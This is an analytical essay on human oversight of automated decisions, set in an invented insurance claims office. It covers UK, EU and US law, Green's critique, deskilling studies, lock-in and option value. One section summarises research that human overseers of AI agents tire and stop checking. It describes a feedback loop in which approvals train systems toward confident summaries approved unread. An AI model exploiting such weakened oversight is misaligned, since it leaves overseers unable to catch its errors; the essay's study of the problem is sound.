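The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation may make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information.

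A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

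For the intelligence services, the same Act uses a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A veto button that nobody presses would be enough to keep an intelligence service's decisions from counting as entirely automated, but it should not be enough for an insurer's.

### US states

Some American states regulate health insurance denials directly. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which is too short for such a review. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force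 since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and use independent medical judgement.

California's privacy regulator has adopted wider rules on automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules define human involvement in unusually concrete terms. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Unless all three conditions are met, the business must treat the decision as automated.

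### The rules in the claims office

The invented office handles car and home claims. The table compares two roles its staff could have: approving every claim, or exception review, in which the system settles the 8,000 ordinary claims.

| Rule | A reviewer approves every claim | Exception review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside the restriction if the review is meaningful | The ordinary claims need a legal exception, and claimants need a way to reach a person |
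| UK rules since February 2026 | No extra safeguards if the review is meaningful | Allowed with the four safeguards, unless the claim involves sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| California's health insurance law | Does not cover car and home claims; for health claims, a qualified professional must make each denial | Does not cover car and home claims; for health claims, the system could not refuse care as unnecessary |

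Whether approval is legally safer depends on staffing. If the office keeps only five reviewers, who sign 6,250 claims a month unread, a court could well treat the decisions on those claims as solely automated. The office would then be making automated decisions without a legal exception or any safeguards. An office that openly used exception review would at least know that it needed both.

In the EU, exception review raises the question of whether automation is "necessary" for performing an insurance contract. A claimant could argue that it isn't, because insurers paid windscreen claims for decades without it. The office can avoid this argument by asking claimants for explicit consent, but it then needs examiners for anyone who refuses. It could also let the system pay claims in full, since few claimants would object to that, and send every proposed refusal or reduction to a person.

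### Green's objection

Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm even when organisations obey them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the tool had recommended for release.

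Much of this research concerns older and simpler tools, but people also caught few of the errors in more recent experiments. Green does mention an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. These mixed results are a reason to test each arrangement instead of assuming that oversight either works or fails.

Green also claims that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court allowed judges to consult the tool's scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score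 that isn't allowed to change any has no purpose. He argues that if the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have kept the tool out of sentencing.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the organisations that build or adopt a system to the individuals who use it. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the department had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

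Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be banned, however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, software can do most of the work. Green accepts that too much human involvement could make the results worse in such cases.

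If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also have to produce evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. The public or an elected body would review the report and could reject it. He models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring its staff after adopting the system.

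The claims office could produce such evidence by running a seeded test on closed files before it bought the system. If the test supported human review of unusual claims but not of ordinary ones, managers could no longer answer doubts about how the system handled ordinary claims by promising that a person would check them. They would have to show that the system handled those claims well enough alone, or give them to examiners.

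A short trial could still overstate how well reviewers perform, since their attention tends to fall as approvals become routine. A private insurer also has no elected council to answer to, so a regulator would have to fill that role. But Green's central demand is reasonable: an organisation that relies on human oversight to justify a risky system should have to show that the oversight works.

### What a responsible person still provides

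Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A claimant who loses $2,000 may want someone who can explain the decision, change it, and answer for it if it was wrong. A named person can do all three even if she catches few errors.

The SCHUFA case supports the point about explanation, because nobody would tell OQ how her score came about. Naming a person on the letter would have helped her only if that person could find out. An examiner who sees only the word "refuse" cannot explain a refusal either, so the office has to keep a record of the system's reasons and give the examiner access to it.

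A right of appeal also helps less than it seems. Green objects that it puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Of the system's 160 errors on ordinary claims, 120 were wrongful refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of those claimants appeal and a person corrects every refusal they appeal. Then 30 get their money and 90 do not. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept issuing unlawful welfare debts for years even though people could dispute them.

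Liability is the hardest part of the reply to assess. If the named person is a reviewer with three minutes per file, the rule makes them the scapegoat that Green describes. The rule works better if the manager who chose the system and set the staffing answers for it, and reviewers answer only for mistakes they had a fair chance to notice. Article 26 partly supports this division, because a deployer breaches its own duty if it denies its overseers the authority or support they need.

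The reply therefore justifies having a responsible manager and a well-staffed appeals desk, but not having a person approve all 10,000 claims, because claimants can get an explanation and a fresh decision without that approval.

### When the required step stops helping

A compulsory check may improve decisions when legislators introduce it and make them worse later. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every claim, and reviewers catch 30% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. If an early version of the system gets 10% of the 8,000 ordinary claims wrong, reviewers reduce the errors from 800 to 632. Once the system gets only 2% wrong, the same reviewers raise them from 160 to 190. Rearranging the break-even condition for review gives the turning point:

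e = w/(c + w) = 0.01/0.31 ≈ 3.2%.

Below that error rate, approving ordinary claims takes 1,600 hours a month, costs about $67,000, and makes the decisions worse. The law still requires it because legislators defined the duty by whether a person is present rather than by results.

An office may keep human approval even when it is free to end it. Under Article 22, ending approval would turn 8,000 claims a month into solely automated decisions, which need a legal exception and safeguards. Keeping reviewers therefore helps the office legally, whether or not they improve accuracy. A manager who removed them would also face questions about every later mistake by the system, while the 30 extra errors that reviewers make each month look like ordinary human slips.

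The AI Act could also make a poor arrangement harder to change. High-risk systems already in use when the new duties start will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. An insurer that prices health cover with an older system therefore has a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would make it easier to oversee. This exemption is indefinite except for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

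Legislators can write rules that are easier to revise. British ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement without a new Act, and Utah's pilot of AI prescribing replaces doctors' advance approval with later checks as experience accumulates. A law could also let an organisation stop requiring human approval for a class of decisions once seeded tests show that approval adds errors, as long as people can still appeal. But an office that stood to save $67,000 a month by ending approval would benefit if its reviewers failed the test, and could make failure likely by giving them too little time. A regulator would therefore have to choose the seeded cases and set the working conditions for the test.

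## Why a division of authority is hard to reverse

The law is one of several things that can keep an office in an arrangement it would no longer choose. Suppose the claims office adopts the split, so that the system decides the 8,000 ordinary claims a month, eight examiners decide the 2,000 unusual ones, and the other 32 examiners leave. Three years later the system starts to mishandle ordinary claims, and the managers want people to decide them again. How hard the split is to reverse depends on the money, time and harm involved in returning those claims to people or moving them to another system.

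This cost would have been small in the first week after the change, because most of the 32 examiners could have returned to their old jobs. The cost grows through path dependence, a process in which early choices change the costs and benefits of later ones, and it can grow large enough to cause lock-in.

### Skills that people stop using

Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, worried researchers long before offices used AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers often considered operators unreliable and automated whatever they could, which left operators to monitor the automatic controls and take over if they failed. Bainbridge argued that automation made operators worse at both tasks.

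An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a few years may be a novice again when she takes over. Something has probably gone wrong by then and needs an unusual response. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use. She also has no detailed picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a picture of its current state.

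Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. In the claims office, a system that almost never failed on ordinary claims would give examiners almost no practice at deciding them.

Bainbridge reasoned from research on skill, memory and attention, and did not measure how quickly operators lost their skills. Her argument also applies better to a control room than to a claims office, where an examiner can usually take an hour to look something up. The eight remaining examiners still decide claims every day, so they would keep more of their skill than people who only approved the system's decisions.

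### Measuring the loss

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

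| Polish clinics | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had inflated their earlier results. Zhou (2025), in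 *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived. Deskilling could explain this only if the software failed to make up for the lost skill, whereas a change in the patients would explain both falls. (After adjustment, the smaller fall could be due to chance.)

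Doctors may also have moved their attention elsewhere. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor with reliable software might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on making sure that the camera sees the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues see no harm in this as long as the hospital preserves the ability to work without AI. It would still make the software harder to remove, because the hospital would have to wait for its doctors to readjust. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

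A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing a reversal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Norwegian doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
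|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once people work unaided again. But the trial could have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than at the start. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which might have hidden a loss.

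I would put more weight on the Norwegian result for a hospital that wants to switch its software off.

But in both countries the doctors kept performing colonoscopies, and the software only marked spots for them. The examiners in the claims office would have gone three years without deciding any ordinary claims. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues also point to aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. A large loss of skill after years without practice is therefore plausible, but these trials don't show how large it would be or how long people would need to recover.

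### Overseers who wear out

Having an office's examiners oversee the system may not preserve their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, and she answers one request for approval after another until she stops paying close attention. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to recognise mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

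They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train later versions of a system. If tired examiners approve confident summaries without checking them, training will favour confident summaries, which are even easier to approve unread. The office would then see its approval rate rise and might conclude that the system was improving, while losing the evidence that would have justified a reversal.

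This argument combines tiredness, which passes, with loss of skill, which may take months to reverse. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testers blocked fewer of them late in a session than early on. That looks more like fatigue or habit than lost ability, and a break might fix it. The evidence for lasting harm is less direct. It includes programmers' own reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but that finding does not show that they had become worse at catching errors.

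Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions while trying to keep track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

### Experts whom nobody trains

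Even if the eight examiners keep their skills, they will eventually leave. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. If 10% of the office's examiners leave each year (an invented figure), about three of the eight will remain after ten years.

Replacement examiners may be hard to train. New examiners used to learn on windscreen claims before moving on to claims with conflicting documents or rare policy clauses, but the system now decides the windscreen claims. The office could recruit from competitors, unless they also stop hiring juniors, as some employers of programmers and other office workers are already doing.

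A shortage of experts makes a reversal slow as well as expensive. To take back the ordinary claims, the office needs 32 more examiners. Suppose each needs a year of training, and an experienced examiner can train two people a year while handling her own claims. Eight experienced examiners could train all 32 in two years. With only four, it would take four years. In either case, the office would spend $2.4 million on the trainees' salaries, and the system would continue to mishandle claims during the training.

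Studies of trainees give some reason for optimism. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. That sample is too small to settle much, but the less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse either. Trainees in both studies still did the procedure themselves. The office has a more basic problem, because its trainees would never decide an ordinary claim unless somebody arranged it.

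### Work rebuilt around the system

Once a system makes the decisions, an office adapts other work to it. Garages send their repair estimates in the system's format, software turns its decisions into payments and letters, and the complaints desk looks up its codes. If the office has stopped keeping examiners' notes, a person who takes over a claim may find a list of scores with no account of what happened. She can decide the claim, but somebody has to translate her decision into codes before the payment software can use it.

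The American telephone company AT&T shows how much can depend on one task. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why the company took so long to replace the operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or retire its last manual exchange until 1978. In the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce.

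The rest of AT&T's business relied on the operators who connected calls, even though that task looks narrow. Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who did not know a number. Without them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings, as well as regulators' approval for new prices. It had to teach customers to dial. It also had to change telephone numbers, because callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name, and a dial had only digits. The company solved this by putting letters next to the digits.

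Feigenbaum and Gross capture the problem in a model with one central task, such as connecting calls, and several activities that depend on it, such as billing. A machine saves α/2 on the central task and another α/2 on the activity. The firm also saves β if it uses the same method for both, whether that is people or machines. The cost of one unit of an activity, including its share of the central task, is then:

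| Who does the work | Cost | Cost if α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People do both | 1 − β | 0.80 |
| A machine does only the central task | 1 − α/2 | 0.85 |
| Machines do both | 1 − α − β | 0.50 |

In this example, automating only the central task raises the cost, even though the machine is cheaper than the operators. This happens whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything saves much more, but the firm has to buy machines for every activity, which is profitable only if the machines are good enough and the market is large enough.

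The same reasoning applies to a firm that wants to return work to people, although Feigenbaum and Gross did not model that case. Suppose machines do everything, and people then become as cheap as the machine at the central task. Returning that task to people would still raise the total cost by 0.2, because the activities around it would no longer match. The change would lower the total cost only if people could do the task for over 0.2 less than the machine. Likewise, even if examiners in the claims office became somewhat better than the system at ordinary claims, returning those claims to them might not be worthwhile.

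AT&T's 89 years overstate the power of this mechanism. In the early 1900s the company's tests found that automatic equipment neither saved much money nor improved service, so keeping the operators was probably the right choice. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the later delay to small towns, where there was less to gain. Manual switching was very complicated in an exchange with 45,000 subscribers, which has about a billion possible connections, but a village exchange could manage with a few operators. AT&T was also moving from people to machines, so the case is only indirect evidence of how hard it is to move back.

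The automation of telephone exchanges offers evidence on what happens to the people who did the work. Feigenbaum and Gross used newspaper reports and census records to compare cities before and after they changed to dial telephones. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the change cut the number of operators by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. In a companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, they found that former operators were more likely than similar workers to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work a decade later. Younger women went into clerical and service jobs instead. A company that wanted its operators back after ten years would have found that many had moved on and that few young women had learned the work.

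### Suppliers and managers

If the office bought its system, it also depends on the supplier. The supplier's software may hold the office's confidence thresholds, its rules for routing claims and the record of past corrections, and the supplier may limit which of these the office can change or export. If the office switched to another supplier, it would have to check the new system's calibration for each kind of claim and run its seeded tests again.

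This dependence gives the supplier bargaining power. Suppose it would cost the office $1.5 million to move to an equally good system, which it would use for five years. Its present supplier could charge almost $300,000 a year more than the rival, and the office would still not save money by leaving. The office could weaken this power by asking, before it signs, for its records in a format that other systems can read. The logic is standard economics, but the amounts depend on contract terms that companies seldom publish, so it is hard to know how much AI suppliers gain.

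Managers may resist a reversal even when it would benefit the organisation. The manager who chose the system told the board that it would reduce errors, and 32 people lost their jobs on her recommendation. To reverse the decision, she would have to admit that the plan had failed, and she may also be the one who decides whether to run the test that would reveal the failure. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing money between parts of a company. When an earlier investment had gone badly, students who had chosen it themselves put more money into it than students who had not. The money was imaginary, though, and a real manager also has colleagues who can overrule her.

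Real cases are harder to interpret. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Strowger offered his switch to the Bell System, the telephone group that AT&T came to lead, and got no reply. Bell's managers valued the flexibility and intelligence of human operators. They may have been defending a business they had built around operators, but AT&T's later tests suggested that they had been right at the time. Likewise, a manager who keeps an AI system because she believes in it may look just like one who keeps it to protect her reputation.

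### How a small lead can decide the outcome

These mechanisms affect one organisation at a time, but organisations also influence one another. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a market in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose insurers are choosing between two claims systems, A and B. Half start out preferring A and half B, they arrive in random order, and each chooses once. Each earlier adopter of a system adds r to its value for later insurers, perhaps because more garages support its format.

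Consider an insurer that prefers B. With no earlier adopters, B is worth g more to her than A. If A already has *m* adopters and B has *n*, she will choose A when

rm > g + rn, or m − n > g/r.

Suppose that, before counting other adopters, A is worth 10 to an insurer and B is worth 20, so the taste gap (g) is 10. If each adopter of a system adds 2 to its value (r = 2), the insurer chooses A once it leads by more than 5 adopters. For example, if A has 21 adopters and B has 15, A is worth 10 + 42 = 52 and B is worth 20 + 30 = 50. From then on, both kinds of insurer choose A, so its lead keeps growing.

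Until one system is six adopters ahead, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one at random, like a coin toss. Reaching that lead takes 36 adopters on average, and either system may win. The chance order in which the first few dozen insurers choose therefore decides what hundreds of later ones use, including those that would have preferred the other system.

The cost of changing this outcome rises with A's lead. When A is 50 adopters ahead, it is worth 2 × 50 − 10 = 90 more than B, even to an insurer that prefers B. A regulator that wanted to keep B in use would have to pay each new adopter more than 90, nine times the insurer's original preference for B. This is why Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

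Arthur's model leaves out much that matters in an office. Its adopters cannot wait or change their minds, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) adapted the idea to single organisations in *Organizational Path Dependence*. In their account, managers start with a wide choice. Some decision, perhaps a minor one, then sets off a self-reinforcing process that narrows the realistic options until the organisation is locked in, though it usually keeps some room for variation.

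They name four ways in which a choice can reinforce itself, all of which could occur in an insurance company. If the car department uses the system, the home department can share its forms and rules by using it too. Each new piece of payment software that fits the system makes the system more valuable. As staff get better at using the system, they have less reason to try anything else. Ambitious employees learn it because they expect everyone to be using it in a few years, which makes that outcome more likely.

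An outsider will find it hard to tell lock-in from a series of sensible decisions, because every department may also adopt a system that is simply good. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, also expect AI to become part of an organisation's structure over time, but they think organisations may still move back and forth between central and local decision-making. Their framework is purely theoretical, so it cannot show how often that happens.

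### How often lock-in does harm

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. Puffert, who took the other side in the debate, summarises their case in *Path dependence*. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often persist, but sometimes this does no harm because the alternatives are no better. In other cases a better alternative exists, but nobody could have foreseen it, or switching to it would cost more than it is worth. They count persistence as a real failure only when people could have profited from avoiding or correcting the worse outcome and did not. They argued that nobody had found a convincing example of such a failure.

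The QWERTY keyboard was usually cited as an inferior standard that had become hard to replace. The economic historian Paul David argued that it won because typing schools happened to teach it first, and that it then kept out the better Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for Dvorak's large advantage came from dubious experiments. Other studies put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most and concluded that retraining typists would never pay for itself.

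Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged Arthur's example in which all adopters end up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 but gains 3. Everyone picks A, although after 90 adoptions A is worth 19 and B would have been worth 31. They replied that B's owner could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price later. Puffert answered that people often cannot tell in advance which technology will improve faster.

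Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is persuasive for competition between AI suppliers, because suppliers own their systems and can afford to offer early customers a discount. It is much weaker for a return to human decisions. Nobody owns the practice of having examiners decide claims, so no company would profit from subsidising it until enough people had relearned the work.

Their standard also depends on whose losses count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival system would make 100 fewer errors a month, that each error costs the claimant $1,000 and the office $50 in handling complaints, and that switching costs $1.5 million. The office would save $60,000 a year and take 25 years to recover the money. If claimants' losses were counted as well, the switch would pay for itself in about 14 months. Keeping the current system is therefore efficient for the office but not for the people it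 serves. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that claimants would leave for a better insurer, but most people rarely make a claim and have little idea how accurately their insurer decides claims.

### Whether AI makes a reversal cheaper

AI may itself lower these costs. Coding agents can rewrite the software that connects a claims system to payments and letters, and convert old records to a new format. A language model can read thousands of closed files and work out which rules the examiners seem to have followed. If this work becomes cheap, organisations may find it much easier to change arrangements that earlier organisations were locked into. The next table is based on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of rewriting software and converting records by three quarters.

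| Invented figures | Return ordinary claims to people | Move them to another system |
|---|---|---|
| Training 32 examiners | $2.4 million | – |
| Rewriting software | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Converting records | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Ending the contract early | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $3.9 million | $1.5 million |
| Total with AI's help | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |

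AI reduces the cost of moving to another system by 60%, but the cost of returning the claims to people by only 23%. It would therefore do more to help the office choose among AI systems than to help it choose people instead of AI. The table leaves out the new examiners' wages after their training, which would add $2.4 million a year.

AI could help with the training too. It might give trainees closed files to decide and immediately explain any mistakes, which would supply some of the practice with feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. If this halved the training time, the cost of returning the claims to people would fall to $1.8 million. But a model can't recover what nobody recorded, such as an examiner's suspicions about a garage. The office would also need people who understood the claims well enough to check the rules the model inferred from old files, because those rules might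 repeat the examiners' mistakes.

Even if cheaper software cut the cost of moving to the more accurate rival to $600,000, an office that counted only its own costs would need ten years to recover the money, because its claimants would still bear the losses. If the office counted those losses too, the move would pay for itself in about six months.

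## Paying to keep a way back

An organisation can make a reversal cheaper before it knows whether it will want one. It can keep some people deciding cases without the system, keep records that other software can read, or negotiate an easy exit from its contract. It pays for these precautions now and gets little back if the system keeps working well. Economists worked out how to value this kind of flexibility in the 1970s, while thinking about land and forests.

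### What flexibility is worth

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose differently after learning more. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) applied the idea to irreversible environmental damage, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) applied it to a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The city could postpone the road and still build it later, but it couldn't get the forests back after building it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

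Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a landowner and two periods. If she develops the land now, it stays developed. If she preserves it, she learns next period what each use is worth and picks the better one. Let D and P be the next-period benefits of developed and preserved land. Then

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

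where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what she can expect if she chooses after learning, and the second is what she can expect if she chooses now. The difference is never negative, because somebody who has learned more can always make the choice she would have made anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had worked with the second term.

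Suppose the invented claims office could let the system decide all ordinary claims next year. Compared with keeping people on those claims, this would gain $2.4 million if the system keeps working and lose $3 million if it starts to fail, which has a 25% chance of happening. The average gain is $1.05 million, so a manager who plans on averages would commit to the system. If she could wait and see, she would use it only if it worked, and her average gain would be $1.8 million. The option value is the difference, $750,000.

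She still shouldn't wait, because keeping all 32 examiners for another year would cost $2.4 million in wages. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that a firm should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting.

The OECD lists the conditions for this kind of value as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. An office can easily fail to meet the last condition by never measuring the system's errors. It will then know no more next year than it does now, and flexibility is worth nothing to it. Even when all three conditions hold, the argument for flexibility can fail, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, if the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. An office that badly needed this year's savings might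 be in that position.

### Two plans for the claims office

The office can keep some flexibility for less than the cost of waiting. Plan A removes all 32 examiners of ordinary claims and saves $2.4 million a year. Plan B keeps eight of them to decide a quarter of these claims and saves $1.8 million a year. Returning the ordinary claims to people costs $4 million under Plan A, close to the $3.9 million estimated earlier, and $1 million under Plan B. If p is the chance of a reversal within the year, the expected net saving is 2.4 − 4p million dollars under Plan A and 1.8 − p million dollars under Plan B.

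| Chance of reversal (all figures invented) | Plan A nets | Plan B nets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.20 million | $1.75 million |
| 20% | $1.60 million | $1.60 million |
| 25% | $1.40 million | $1.55 million |
| 40% | $0.80 million | $1.40 million |

Nobody knows p precisely, but the managers only have to decide whether it is above or below 20%.

The result depends heavily on the $1 million cost of a reversal under Plan B. The office would need 24 new examiners instead of 32. If working beside colleagues who still decide ordinary claims lets them train in six months, their salaries come to $900,000. That leaves $100,000 for software and records, which is enough only if both still accommodate human decisions. If training takes a full year, a reversal costs $1.9 million. At a 25% chance of reversal, Plan B then nets about $1.33 million and Plan A is better. The break-even chance of reversal rises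 to about 29%.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) also suggests that the speed of relearning matters. In its model, people copy more successful colleagues, and their skills grow with practice and shrink with reliance on AI. If expert work is worth 1, experts take up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everybody relies on AI and has lost the skill, unaided work spreads again only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. When people relearn twice as fast, that threshold rises to 0.49, so unaided work returns after a smaller decline in the AI. The speed at which skills fade does not affect the threshold. Lambiotte has no data, and the people in his model choose for themselves instead of taking orders from a manager. But the model suggests that an office should spend at least as much on making retraining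 quick as on preventing decay. In the model, the cost of leaving also grows with the time people have relied on AI, so the office would have to update its $4 million estimate every year.

### Reducing the reserve's extra errors

The table leaves out the extra errors made under Plan B. The eight reserve examiners decide 2,000 ordinary claims a month and get 6% of them wrong, where the system would get 2% wrong. If their rulings stand, the office makes 120 errors a month on those claims instead of 40, or 960 more a year. At a 25% chance of reversal, Plan B is $150,000 a year better than Plan A, but that advantage disappears if the extra errors cost more than about $156 each.

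They may cost less than that, because examiners and the system make different kinds of mistake. With the invented costs used earlier ($200 for a wrongful payment and $2,000 for a wrongful refusal), the examiners' 120 errors cost $51,000 a month and the system's 40 errors cost $62,000. The reserve would then increase the number of errors but reduce the harm.

An office that wants fewer errors as well could use what Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose. A person and an AI system decide each case separately, and neither sees the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. With h as a person's chance of being right and m as the system's, and if all their mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

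hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, only the first person is right, and only the system is right. For ordinary claims, h is 0.94 and m is 0.98, so the result is 99.4%. Errors on the 2,000 claims fall to about 12 a month. The examiner and the system disagree on about 155 claims, and reading those a second time costs about $3,900.

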